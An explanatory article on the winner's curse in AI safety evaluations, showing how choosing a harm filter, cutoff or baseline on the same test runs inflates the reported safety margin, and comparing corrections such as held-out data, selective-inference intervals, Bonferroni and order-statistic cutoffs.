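# Choosing an AI safety threshold on the same runs that report its margin: the bias this creates and how well it can be corrected

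## Safety thresholds, safety margins and the winner's curse

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something harmful, or how much it could help someone who means harm. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards. Many of these decisions depend on a numerical threshold that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones. The distance between the result and the threshold serves as evidence of how safe the system is.

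When a developer tries several options, picks the one that did best, and reports that same result as the measure of safety, the safety margin usually looks wider than it is. The best result usually owes something to luck, which does not carry over to new data. Economists and statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. It can occur even when everyone involved is honest and every measurement is sound.

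### From single runs to a release decision

The smallest unit of an evaluation is a run, which is one execution of an AI system on one test task, scored once. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company gave its new language model, Grok, several thousand harmful requests in six languages, and a separate model graded whether Grok had helped or refused. Each request, with its answer and grade, is a run. The fraction of runs in which Grok helped was 0.00, to two decimals, and 0.01 when the request came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to stop a model from refusing.

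A rate like that can't be used to pass or fail a system until someone decides what rate would be too high. The pass limit is the worst measured result at which a system still passes. For example, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests about restricted biology and chemistry to qualify for deployment. The safety margin is how far the system's result falls on the safe side of the pass limit. With a limit of 5%, a model that answers 2% of restricted requests has a margin of three percentage points.

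A release gate is a rule that lets a model be released only if an evaluation result meets a pass limit. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), evaluations are "a precondition for release", and the company is to allow for "appropriate safety margins" when it accepts the remaining risk. But the framework has no numeric pass limit, and the final decision rests on an overall judgment of the evidence, which leaves the company considerable discretion.

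Many evaluations test a safeguard around the model as well as the model itself. A common safeguard is a filter, a second program that scores each output for how harmful it seems, often between 0 and 1. The filter flags an output if its score reaches a cutoff. This cutoff applies to each output separately, unlike the pass limit, which applies to the rate over all the runs.

Developers often leave the cutoff at 0.5. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, two of three filters had their highest F1 scores at a cutoff near 0.1. F1 combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of flagged items that are harmful. The third filter's score barely changed with the cutoff. These results support tuning the cutoff, but the peak near 0.1 comes from the same data as the scores, so part of its lead over neighbouring cutoffs may be luck.

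### A filter and 200 harmful outputs

Suppose a developer wants to put a filter on a language model. The developer collects 200 runs in which the model produced a harmful output and counts how many the filter fails to flag. The filter passes if it misses at most 5% of them, or ten runs.

The developer might have ten separately designed filters, each with its cutoff already set. The developer runs all ten on the same 200 outputs and adopts the one with the fewest misses.

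The developer may instead have only one filter and need to set its cutoff. A low cutoff catches nearly every harmful output but also blocks many harmless ones, which annoys users. Filters in production therefore run at a small false-positive rate, as *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) notes. To block as few harmless outputs as possible and still pass, the developer chooses the highest cutoff with no more than ten misses. This only works if the scores are spread out. One reasoning-based filter in the same paper put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the cutoff. When limited to 1% false positives, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches.

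Either way, the developer has chosen a candidate and measured its miss rate on the same 200 runs used to choose it. This uncorrected miss rate is the naive estimate.

### Why the chosen candidate's result is partly luck

A filter's true miss rate is the share it would miss of an endless supply of similar harmful outputs. The rate measured on 200 runs only approximates this, and would differ somewhat on another 200. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a filter that truly misses 6%, it is about 1.7 percentage points on 200 runs, or three to four misses. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average estimate over many repetitions. If the developer picked the filter before the test, its measured miss rate has a standard error but no bias from selection.

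Now suppose ten filters all have a true miss rate of 6%, so none should pass the 5% limit. Each has about a one-in-three chance of passing by luck, by missing ten or fewer of the 200 outputs. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one passes is above 98%, though real filters tend to miss the same hard outputs, which lowers that figure. Suppose the best filter misses seven. The developer reports a miss rate of 3.5% and a margin of 1.5 percentage points, but on new outputs the filter again misses about 6%, one point over the limit. The margin was overstated because the developer chose the filter with the fewest misses, not because anyone made a measurement mistake.

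In practice the candidates differ, and the winner is often better than average as well as lucky. The test data cannot separate the two, as Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Valuing Winners* for randomized experiments such as website A/B tests. They distinguish two ways to measure the curse. Suppose the chosen filter caught 96.5% of the harmful outputs in the test but truly catches 94%, while the best of the ten filters truly catches 95%. The naive estimate of 96.5% is 2.5 points above the chosen filter's true value and 1.5 points above the best filter's. The 1-point difference is regret, the loss from picking the wrong filter. A safety margin should be corrected for the full 2.5 points, because users will get the chosen filter.

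When a developer chooses among many cutoffs for one filter, all the cutoffs are tested on the same 200 scores, and an output that slips through at a low cutoff also slips through at every higher one. The cutoffs' results therefore rise and fall together, which makes it harder for a single cutoff to do well by luck alone. The search is still biased, because it raises the cutoff until one more step would bring the eleventh miss. If the scores are finely graded, the measured miss rate is exactly 5%, and the true rate at that cutoff is above 5% in about 58 cases out of 100. The developer therefore has no margin to overstate, but the verdict that the filter passes can be wrong.

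The same thing happens when developers tune the prompts and programs around a language model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, warn that once test items are reused for tuning, the winning candidate's score may not match its performance on fresh data. The size of the gap depends mainly on the number of candidates, how much they differ and the number of runs.

### The origin of the term in oil auctions

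The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco) published an article on competitive bidding in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*. They coined the term in that article, according to *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer. Arco had once won everything it bid on in a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the three had the job of preventing a repeat. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) credits them with the first discussion of the idea.

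When several oil companies bid for the right to drill on the same tract, it is worth about the same to each of them, but none knows how much oil is there. Each relies on an estimate from its own experts, which may be too high or too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win. *On Competitive Bidding* (Oren and Williams, 1975) quotes three Arco researchers, who concluded that a company's estimates can be right on average over all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins. Oren and Williams's own model supported this conclusion for a much wider range of cases.

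Thaler describes two versions of the curse. In the harsher one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the milder one, the winner may still make a profit, but a smaller one than it expected. In the filter example, the chosen filter may likewise miss more than 5% of new outputs, or it may stay under that limit by a smaller margin than the developer reported.

The effect is easy to produce in a classroom. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost an average of $2.01. Similarly, a safety test that is somewhat pessimistic on average can still overstate the safety of the candidate it selects.

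The evidence from real oil leases is less clear. One analysis that Thaler reports found that 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico lost an average of $192,128 each. Another analysis of the same sales used different assumptions about prices and discount rates and found that the companies made money, although 12 of the 18 it examined would have done better by bidding less.

The winner's curse also depends on the number of rivals. According to the 1971 article, a bidder who wins against 50 others should feel "ill." A sensible bidder lowers the bid before the auction, and AAPG Explorer quotes the economist John Kagel's advice to lower it a little more when there are more than two or three bidders. Likewise, the correction to a naive estimate should be larger when the estimate was selected from more candidates.

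A developer who compares filters is a single party choosing among many candidates, whereas an auction has many bidders for one tract. The developer's situation has its own name, the optimizer's curse, which Berman and colleagues trace to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. Most later literature uses "winner's curse" for both.

### Changing the cutoff, the pass limit or the baseline

Suppose the developer has a single filter, and it fails its first test with 12 misses, a rate of 6%. The developer could turn this into a pass in several ways, not all of which involve luck.

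The developer can lower the cutoff until only ten misses remain. The filter then blocks more outputs and will very likely miss fewer harmful ones in use. But because the 200 runs determined how far to lower the cutoff, the new figure partly reflects sampling luck, and an uncorrected estimate from the same runs tends to be too favourable.

The developer can also leave the filter alone and raise the pass limit to 7%, so that the filter passes with a margin of one percentage point. The 6% is still as good an estimate as before, since nobody picked the filter for its result. But the new limit changes what a pass means, and no statistical correction can fix that, because the measured rate contains no selection bias to subtract. This problem needs a different remedy, such as a dated record of the limit from before the test.

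The baseline is a less clear-cut case. A developer might set a limit by comparison, requiring that a model do no better than human experts at a dangerous task, or no worse than the previous model at refusing harmful requests. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI prints human scores next to the model's. On ProtocolQA, a set of questions about failed laboratory experiments, both scores are 0.79. The human scores come from earlier studies, and xAI notes that they probably underestimate experts with experience in the particular field. xAI does not use them as a pass limit. If a developer did, the margin on ProtocolQA would be zero, and a stronger group of experts who scored 0.85 would raise it to 0.06 with no change to the model.

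Whether to compare a model with novices or specialists is a judgment about which comparison matters, much like the choice of a pass limit, and luck has little to do with it. But the baseline is measured on a limited number of people or runs, so it has its own standard error. A developer who has results from five similar groups of specialists and uses the highest-scoring group has probably picked one that scored high partly by luck, which makes the limit too lenient. This is also the winner's curse, but the bias is in the limit, and the model's own result can be accurate.

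### Terms for measuring and removing the luck

A confidence bound is a figure computed from the data by a method that puts the true value on the safe side of the bound in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For one filter picked in advance, ten misses in 200 give an upper bound of about 8.3% on the true miss rate. The bound drops below 5% only with four misses or fewer, so a gate that requires the bound to meet the limit is much stricter than one that requires only the measured rate to meet it.

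Unlike that bound, a simultaneous bound holds for a winner chosen from ten candidates, because it covers every candidate at once. *ShiftGuard* (2026) applies this idea to image classifiers. The candidate cutoffs are fixed before anyone looks at the labels of the calibration images, which are reserved for choosing a cutoff. If new images come from the same population, there is then at least a 95% probability that every candidate's true error rate is no higher than its own bound.

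Held-out data are runs that the developer uses only to measure the chosen candidate. *LEC* (2025), a method for deciding when to accept a model's answer, likewise learns its cutoff from calibration data alone and keeps it fixed on the test data. In the filter example, the developer would need to measure the chosen candidate on a fresh set of harmful outputs.

The bootstrap draws many new data sets from the observed runs, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the result on each one to measure how much it varies. A bootstrap correction also repeats the choice of the winner on each data set. It then estimates the average inflation in the winner's result and subtracts it from the naive estimate.

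## What theory predicts about the size of the bias

In simple cases, probability theory gives the average inflation of the winning candidate's result without resampling. The direction of the bias follows from almost no assumptions. Its size depends partly on how strongly the candidates' errors are correlated.

### Why the best result is too good on average

The best of the ten filters is the one with the lowest true miss rate. On any set of runs, the lowest measured miss rate is no higher than the best filter's measured rate, since the best filter is one of the ten. Over many sets of runs, the best filter's measured rate averages its true rate, because it was not chosen for its measured rate. So the lowest measured rate is, on average, no higher than the best filter's true rate. The two are equal only if the best filter has the lowest measured rate on every set of runs.

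Berman and colleagues derive the same result from Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex function, such as the maximum, is at least as large as the function applied to the averages. When the selected filter is not the best one, the regret adds to the overstatement.

### Ten filters with the same true miss rate

The size is easiest to calculate when all K candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard error. The winner's average bias is then one standard error times the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution:

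E[max] = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴷ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The largest draw is x when one draw lands at x and the other K − 1 fall below it, and any of the K draws can be the largest. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) evaluates this integral to get the average distance between the smallest and largest draw, which is 3.078 for ten draws. By symmetry, the largest draw is on average half that distance above the mean, or 1.539.

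In the earlier example, all ten filters have a true miss rate of 6%. The standard error on 200 runs is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200), or 1.68 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.539, the factor for the best of ten, gives a bias of 2.58 points, so the selected filter's measured miss rate averages about 3.4%. Against a 5% pass limit, it appears to have a margin of 1.6 points, but its true margin is minus 1 point.

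The normal curve slightly overestimates the effect of luck here, because miss counts are whole numbers that can't fall below zero. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives the winner an average of 7.1 misses, or 3.6%, for an apparent margin of 1.4 points. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of filters.

| Filters tested | Expected maximum, in standard errors | √(2 ln K) | Winner's average reported miss rate (exact) |
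|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 5.1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.2% |

The third column shows a common rule of thumb. It gives the right growth rate for very large K but is too high at realistic values of K, by about 40% for ten candidates. Even for 4,096 draws, the rule gives 4.08, while *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* finds a simulated average of 3.63.

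The rule is more useful as an upper bound, and the proof is short. For any positive t, Jensen's inequality gives exp(t·E[max]) ≤ E[exp(t·max)]. The right-hand side is at most the sum of E[exp(tZ)] over all K draws, which is K·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max] ≤ (ln K)/t + t/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 ln K), where it equals √(2 ln K). The proof doesn't assume independence, so the bound also holds for candidates whose errors are correlated.

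The bias grows slowly with the number of filters tried. Going from ten filters to a hundred adds about one standard error, which is less than the first ten contribute. A developer who tried only a handful of filters therefore can't assume that the bias is negligible.

### Noise, closeness and correlation

The bias is proportional to the standard error, so it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. With 800 runs instead of 200, the best of the ten filters has a measured rate of about 4.7% and still appears to pass. With 2,000 runs, its measured rate is about 5.2% and, on average, it fails as it should.

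The effects of closeness and correlation are easiest to see with two candidates. The winner's result overstates its true value by a·φ(d/a) on average, where d is the gap between the candidates' true values, a is the standard error of the difference between their results, and φ is the standard normal density. For example, if two filters' results each have a standard error of 1.7 points and their errors are independent, a is 2.4 points. The winner's result then overstates its performance by an average of 0.95 points when the filters are equally good, 0.87 when they truly differ by one point, and 0.1 when they differ by five.

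*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) also reported that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, though with faulty numbers. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the fault to their simulation model, and the corrected figures show the same pattern.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, argue that the curse can be a problem in large samples as well as small ones. Whether the bias matters depends on the gap between candidates relative to the noise, and some candidates could be close enough together for it to matter however large the sample.

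Their main example is JOBSTART, a randomized trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. They simulated trials with similar noise and chose the site with the highest estimate each time. When training had no effect anywhere, the chosen site's estimate was too high more than 99.9% of the time. This matches simple theory, because the highest estimate can be too low only if all 13 are, which has a chance of 1 in 8,192. With more realistic differences between sites, the estimate was still too high nearly 90% of the time, and the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time. The usual methods worked well once the true differences were one and a half times as large as those estimated in the trial.

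Correlation reduces the bias because errors shared by all the filters don't affect which filter is chosen. For example, an unusually easy batch of 200 harmful outputs makes all ten filters look better than they are, but it doesn't favor any one of them. If every pair of filters has an error correlation of ρ, the bias is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors. At a correlation of 0.8, the bias for ten equal filters falls from 2.6 points to 1.2, and the winner's reported rate is about 4.8%. The ten filters then produce as much selection bias as two or three independent ones.

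### Many cutoffs on one score

Cutoffs on a single filter give an extreme case of correlated results. Suppose the true miss rate is 5% at one cutoff and 6% at a slightly higher one. On 200 runs, the two results differ only by the outputs whose scores fall between the cutoffs, about two on average. For true miss rates p and q, with p the smaller, the correlation between the measured rates is √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))], which here is 0.91. A cutoff halfway between them would be more strongly correlated with both, and even a thousand more cutoffs in that range would differ only in which of those two or so outputs they miss.

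The error that luck can cause is therefore limited, however fine the grid. If someone knew the true miss rates and picked the cutoff where the measured rate fell furthest below the true one, the average error there would be only about 0.63/√n, or 4.4 points for 200 runs, even with an unlimited number of cutoffs. That is 1.25 times the standard error at a cutoff that misses half the outputs, where the standard error is largest. Picking the luckiest of six independent filters, each with that standard error, would give about the same average error.

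The same structure arises when medical researchers estimate how well a treatment works in patients above various levels of a biomarker. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (Morrison and Simon, 2017) notes that these estimates are highly correlated and recommends a bootstrap that resamples the original data, which preserves the correlation. A correction that treats 100 cutoffs as 100 independent candidates would be far too severe.

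### Taking the best result or the first that passes

Instead of testing every filter and taking the best, a developer might test them one at a time and stop at the first with no more than ten misses. If all the filters again truly miss 6%, one that passes has 8.4 misses on average, or 4.2%. The bias is therefore 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 when the developer takes the best of ten.

When the developer takes the best result, each extra candidate increases the bias. When the developer instead stops at the first pass, adding equally bad filters to the queue makes it more likely that one eventually passes, but doesn't change the average bias of the one that does. That bias depends on how far the filter's true miss rate is from the limit. A filter that truly misses 3% nearly always passes, and its bias is about a tenth of a point. One that truly misses 8% can pass only if its measured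 rate is at least three points too low.

Andrews and colleagues fit a fixed threshold into their framework by treating it as a rival candidate whose result has no noise. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), an earlier paper on confidence intervals after selection, instead gives one procedure for the largest result and another for all results above a threshold.

With a single filter, the developer can lower the cutoff until the filter first passes. The measured miss rate is then almost exactly 5%, as the first section explained, so any bias appears in the true rate. The 200 scores divide the scale into 201 gaps, and each gap contains an equal share of future harmful outputs on average. A cutoff that lets ten outputs through sits at the eleventh-lowest score, with eleven gaps below it. The true miss rate therefore averages 11/201, or about 5.5%, which is about half a percentage point over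 the limit. Allowing nine misses instead of ten would lower the average to 10/201, just under 5%.

### Average bias and the bias of a particular choice

All these figures are averages over every threshold the developer might have chosen. The average bias in cases where a particular threshold is chosen can be very different.

Suppose filter A truly misses 4% and filter B truly misses 7%, with independent errors. On 200 runs, B beats A about 9% of the time. Averaged over all cases, the winner's measured miss rate is 0.4 points too low. The bias is under 0.2 points when A wins but 2.6 points when B wins, because B wins only when it gets very lucky. B's measured rate in those cases averages 4.4%. Adding back the average bias of 0.4 points gives 4.8%, so B still appears to meet the 5% limit even though it is truly two points over. The average correction is therefore right across many decisions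 but far too small when the developer has chosen the bad filter.

Confidence intervals have the same problem. Morrison and Simon simulated 1,000 independent estimates of quantities that were all truly zero, each with an ordinary 90% interval. Overall, 90% of the intervals contained zero, but almost none of the intervals for the 65 most extreme estimates did.

Statisticians disagree about which guarantee to ask for. An interval with an unconditional 95% guarantee contains the winner's true value in 95% of all repetitions, counting every winner together. With a conditional guarantee, the 95% holds separately for each candidate, among the repetitions that candidate wins. Andrews and colleagues recommend the unconditional kind by default, since it usually allows narrower intervals, and the conditional kind where only some of the possible winners matter. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible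 Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, put more weight on the conditional kind, because they think a claim made about drug A because it won the trial needs a guarantee about drug A. A release decision looks more like the drug case, because users get one particular filter and don't benefit from coverage that is good on average across the filters the developer might have chosen.

### Confidence intervals for a winner

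The conditional interval of Andrews and colleagues uses the fact that the winner beat the runner-up. Suppose the winning filter missed 3.5% and the runner-up 4.0%. If the errors are independent, the winner's result follows a normal distribution with everything above 4.0% cut off. The interval contains the true miss rates for which 3.5% would be an unsurprising result under this cut-off distribution. The corrected estimate is the true miss rate that would make 3.5% the median of the distribution, and it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

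The drawback of the conditional interval is its width. With a standard error of 1.7 points, the ordinary 95% interval for this filter runs up to 6.8%, already beyond the pass limit. The conditional interval runs up to about 24%, because a result just inside the cut-off point could also come from a very bad filter that was selected by luck. If the runner-up had missed 5.0%, the upper end would be about 11%. Near-ties can make the interval so wide that its expected length is infinite.

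A projection interval avoids this by widening the ordinary interval enough to cover all candidates at once, a form of simultaneous bound. For ten independent candidates, it extends 2.8 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, which gives an upper end of 8.2% here. Its width stays the same no matter how far ahead the winner is.

The hybrid interval combines the two. It is a conditional interval calculated on the assumption that the true value lies inside a 99.5% projection interval, with a small adjustment to keep the overall coverage at 95%. In the example, its upper end can't exceed 9.3%, however close the runner-up is. When one candidate is far ahead, it extends at most about 2.00 standard errors, almost the same as an ordinary interval. It does not keep the conditional interval's guarantee.

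The correction matters much more in some data sets than in others. At the best JOBSTART site, in San Jose, earnings over two years rose by more than $6,500, but a later attempt to copy the programme at 12 other sites found a loss of $1,135. San Jose was so far ahead of the other JOBSTART sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections moved its estimate by at most $3. Their intervals were within about 4% of the ordinary length, while the projection interval was over 47% longer. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone can't explain the later loss. A filter that does worse after release may likewise have been run on different data.

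Their other example had many close competitors. They selected neighbourhoods in 50 American regions by the adult incomes of children from poorer families who grew up there. The ordinary estimates put the selected neighbourhoods' average advantage at 12.25 percentile points of adult income. The hybrid method lowered this to 10.27 and the conditional method to 8.19. The average interval width was 1.13 points for the ordinary estimates, 3.58 for the hybrid method and 21.46 for the conditional method.

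A safety margin needs protection only against overestimates. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) derives a one-sided hybrid bound that uses the whole error allowance of the initial projection step to guard against them. This bound suits a release gate better than a two-sided interval.

The hybrid method's large-sample guarantee assumes a fixed number of candidates and correlations bounded away from one. Neither assumption holds when the candidates are a fine grid of cutoffs on one score. Berman and colleagues also found in their simulations that the method's intervals were wider than necessary.

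### Later alternatives

In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) propose a "zoom correction", a simultaneous bound that concentrates the error allowance on candidates that could plausibly have won. If one candidate is far ahead, the interval shrinks to the ordinary one. The method works under any pattern of correlation, even an unknown one, which is useful when all candidates share the same test data. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models, a standard simultaneous method left nine models that might truly have the highest win rate, and the zoom correction left six.

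The zoom correction would not help much with the ten filters. In the version for unknown correlations, the side of the interval that guards against flattering results stays at full width unless some candidate does worse than the winner by more than four times the interval's half-width. With 200 runs and ten filters, that is about 19 percentage points, so only a filter that missed more than about 22% would start to drop out of the correction. The hybrid method can do better where its assumptions hold. In the simulations in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), its intervals were narrower on average in every setting than those of locally simultaneous inference, the predecessor of the zoom correction.

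Bakshi and colleagues instead choose the winner by a lottery that strongly favors candidates with better results. With ten filters and the setting used in their tests, a filter whose result is one standard deviation (of the ten results) behind the leader's is a tenth as likely to be drawn as the leader. The method can correct for these odds because they are known exactly, and a close runner-up no longer creates a sharp cut-off.

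They compared the methods in simulations that selected the top three candidates. With yes-or-no outcomes, the case closest to safety runs, conditional intervals without a lottery were 70% longer than the lottery intervals when candidates were close together and 19% longer when they were well separated. The lottery intervals were also no longer than those from the zoom correction, which failed to give conditional coverage in a separate test. But the developer has to accept that the lottery may pick a filter other than the top scorer, and has to hold it when making the choice, so the method can't correct a margin from a developer who just took the best result.

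## What held-out data and simultaneous bounds guarantee

The intervals in the previous section correct a winner's result after the choice. A developer can also avoid the need for this correction by planning the test to use either held-out data or a simultaneous bound on the same runs.

### Why held-out runs give an unbiased estimate

Suppose the developer chooses a filter or a cutoff from one set of runs, D, and then measures it on a separate, held-out set. Let ĉ be the chosen candidate, p(c) the true miss rate of candidate c, and p̂(c) its measured miss rate on the held-out runs. For any candidate fixed in advance, the average of p̂(c) is p(c). Once D is known, ĉ is also a fixed candidate. The held-out runs are independent of D, so the luck that helped ĉ win has no effect on them. Therefore:

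E[p̂(ĉ) | D] = p(ĉ)

This is true for every possible D, so the estimate is unbiased for each candidate that might win, including a bad filter that wins only by rare luck. It doesn't matter how many candidates the developer tried or how the search worked.

The guarantee from held-out data depends on two conditions. The developer must fix the cutoff before scoring the held-out runs, and so cannot change it after a bad result and measure again on the same runs. The held-out runs must also be independent draws from the population of outputs that matters, but outputs in actual use may differ from them.

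Held-out runs also allow an exact confidence bound, because the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, just as it does for a filter picked in advance. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. At 95% confidence, this is the true miss rate at which the probability of seeing as few misses as were observed, or fewer, is 5%. The bound is valid for any number of runs and any true rate, and it falls below the true rate only when a count that low had less than a 5% chance of occurring. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies it to one frozen version of an AI analyst at a time, using newly simulated studies.

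### The cost of splitting 200 runs

If the developer chooses the threshold on half of the 200 runs and measures the miss rate on the other half, the standard error of the measurement rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. For a filter with a true miss rate of 6%, the standard error rises from 1.7 percentage points to 2.4.

A gate that requires the 95% upper bound on the miss rate to be within the 5% limit also becomes harder to pass with fewer test runs. A filter picked in advance can be tested on all 200 runs and pass with up to four misses, but a filter tested on 100 held-out runs can have only one. A good filter with a true miss rate of 2% passes the 200-run test 63% of the time and the 100-run test 40% of the time.

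The choice itself also gets noisier with fewer runs. In the earlier example of two filters with true miss rates of 4% and 7%, the worse one is chosen about 9% of the time on 200 runs and about 18% of the time on 100. The same is true of cutoffs. The highest cutoff with at most ten misses in 200 runs has a true miss rate of 5.5% on average, as the previous section showed, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. When the cutoff is chosen from 100 runs, with at most five misses, the average rises to 5.9% and the standard deviation to 2.3 points.

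An uneven split can favor either choosing the threshold or measuring its miss rate, but the held-out set has a minimum size. Showing with 95% confidence that a filter misses no more than 5% takes at least 59 held-out runs, even if it misses none of them. A filter with a 5% miss rate would have a 4.8% chance of no misses in 59 runs, just below the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which studies when a language model should decline to answer, shows how small samples limit what a developer can claim. Its procedure sets the cutoffs on a tuning set, freezes them, and tests them on a separate certification set. The paper limits two failure rates, one to 15% and the other to 50%. With Gemma 2 2B-it, a small Google model, one rule had no failures of either kind. But only 41 cases counted towards the first rate and 22 towards the second, so the upper bounds were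 7% and 13%. Both bounds were within the paper's limits, but neither would meet a 5% limit.

### One split, repeated splits and cross-validation

With a single split, the developer chooses a candidate on the first half of the runs and estimates its true miss rate on the second. A release decision requires this estimate, but the estimate depends partly on which runs fell into each half. Zijun Gao (2025), in *Selective randomization inference for subgroup effects with continuous biomarkers*, warns that random selection can give irreproducible results and can encourage people to manipulate the random seed. Trying many splits and reporting only the best result reintroduces the winner's curse.

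Averaging over many random splits makes the result depend less on any one split. But the selection procedure may choose different filters or cutoffs on different splits. The average then estimates the procedure's average performance when it chooses using 100 runs, rather than the miss rate of any particular filter and cutoff. The splits also share runs, so a hundred splits are much less informative than a hundred separate experiments.

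Cross-validation uses the runs more efficiently. The developer divides the 200 runs into, say, five groups of 40, chooses a candidate on four groups and measures it on the fifth. The developer repeats this until each group has been used once for measurement, then averages the five results. The average estimates how well the procedure does with 160 runs. In the cutoff example, the true miss rate averages 5.6% for a cutoff chosen from 160 runs, compared with 5.5% for one chosen from all 200. On average, cross-validation therefore slightly overestimates the miss rate of a cutoff chosen from all 200 runs, but by less than repeated half-splits, which average 5.9%. The five choices share most of their runs, so the exact binomial bound doesn't apply to the average.

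Cross-validation helps only if the developer repeats the choice in every round. Suppose the developer instead computes a cross-validated miss rate for each of ten finished filters and picks the filter with the lowest. The filters need no training, so the average over the five groups is the miss rate on all 200 runs. The chosen filter's cross-validated rate therefore equals the naive estimate and has the same bias.

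### Ten filters on the same 200 runs

The developer can also keep all 200 runs together and account for the search by testing each filter more strictly. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of filters. With ten filters and a total permitted chance of 5%, each filter gets 0.5%.

The number of misses to allow follows from the binomial distribution. If a filter truly misses 5%, these are its chances of a low count on 200 runs:

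| Misses | Chance of this many or fewer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23% |
| 3 | 0.90% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 58% |

A single filter picked in advance can therefore have up to four misses. The chance of wrongly passing it is 2.6% with a limit of four, which is within the 5% allowance, but 6.2% with a limit of five. Each of the ten filters can have only two misses. If the developer allowed four for each, and all ten had true miss rates just over 5%, the chance of wrongly passing at least one could be as high as 24%, assuming independent results.

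*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives a short proof that the correction works. The chance that at least one unsafe filter passes is at most the sum of each unsafe filter's chance of passing. There are at most ten unsafe filters, each with at most a 0.5% chance, so the total is at most 5%. The proof doesn't assume independence, so the correction also works when the filters miss many of the same outputs, though it is then stricter than necessary.

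In the first section, ten filters each truly missed 6%, and the chance that at least one would pass with ten misses or fewer was above 98%. Allowing only two misses reduces that chance to about 0.4%. The test gets stricter only slowly as filters are added. With 100 filters, the developer can allow one miss each, and with up to about 1,400, a filter with no misses still passes.

The winner's measured miss rate is still biased, so the developer should base the margin on the upper bound. A winner with two misses has a measured rate of 1% and an apparent margin of four percentage points. The upper bound that covers all ten filters is about 4.6%, which supports a margin of only 0.4 points.

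Whether using Bonferroni on all the runs is better than splitting them depends on how many candidates are good. Suppose one filter truly misses 2% and the other nine are much worse. The good filter passes 24% of the time with Bonferroni and up to 40% of the time with a split, because the test on the held-out half needs no correction. If all ten filters truly miss 2% and their results are independent, at least one passes 93% of the time with Bonferroni, while the split still gives 40%.

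### Why ordered cutoffs need no split

A developer who tries many cutoffs on one filter doesn't have to correct for each one. Let c* be the cutoff at which the true miss rate is exactly 5%. The developer doesn't know c*, but it is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the test runs. The unsafe cutoffs are the ones above c*.

Suppose the developer raises the cutoff until one more step would cause an eleventh miss. The chosen cutoff is above c* exactly when ten or fewer of the 200 harmful outputs score below c*. Each output has a 5% chance of scoring below c*, so the probability of ten or fewer is 58%, as in the table above. The first section's figure comes from this calculation.

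If the developer stops before the fifth miss instead, the chosen cutoff is too high only when four or fewer outputs score below c*, which has a 2.6% chance of happening. The developer can therefore allow four misses, the same number as for one filter with a fixed cutoff. This holds whether the search covered ten cutoffs or every possible cutoff, because the result depends only on the count at c*. Ten separate filters share no such boundary, and each adds another chance of passing an unsafe filter.

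The resulting order-statistic rule sets the cutoff at the fifth-lowest score among the 200 harmful outputs. The true miss rate then follows a Beta(5, 196) distribution, with a mean of 2.5% and a 95% probability of being below 4.5%. The developer can calculate which position to use before seeing any scores, because it depends only on the number of runs, the pass limit and the confidence level.

The drawback is a lower cutoff, which blocks more harmless outputs. The developer can measure this increase without bias on any separate sample of harmless outputs, because only harmful outputs determined the cutoff.

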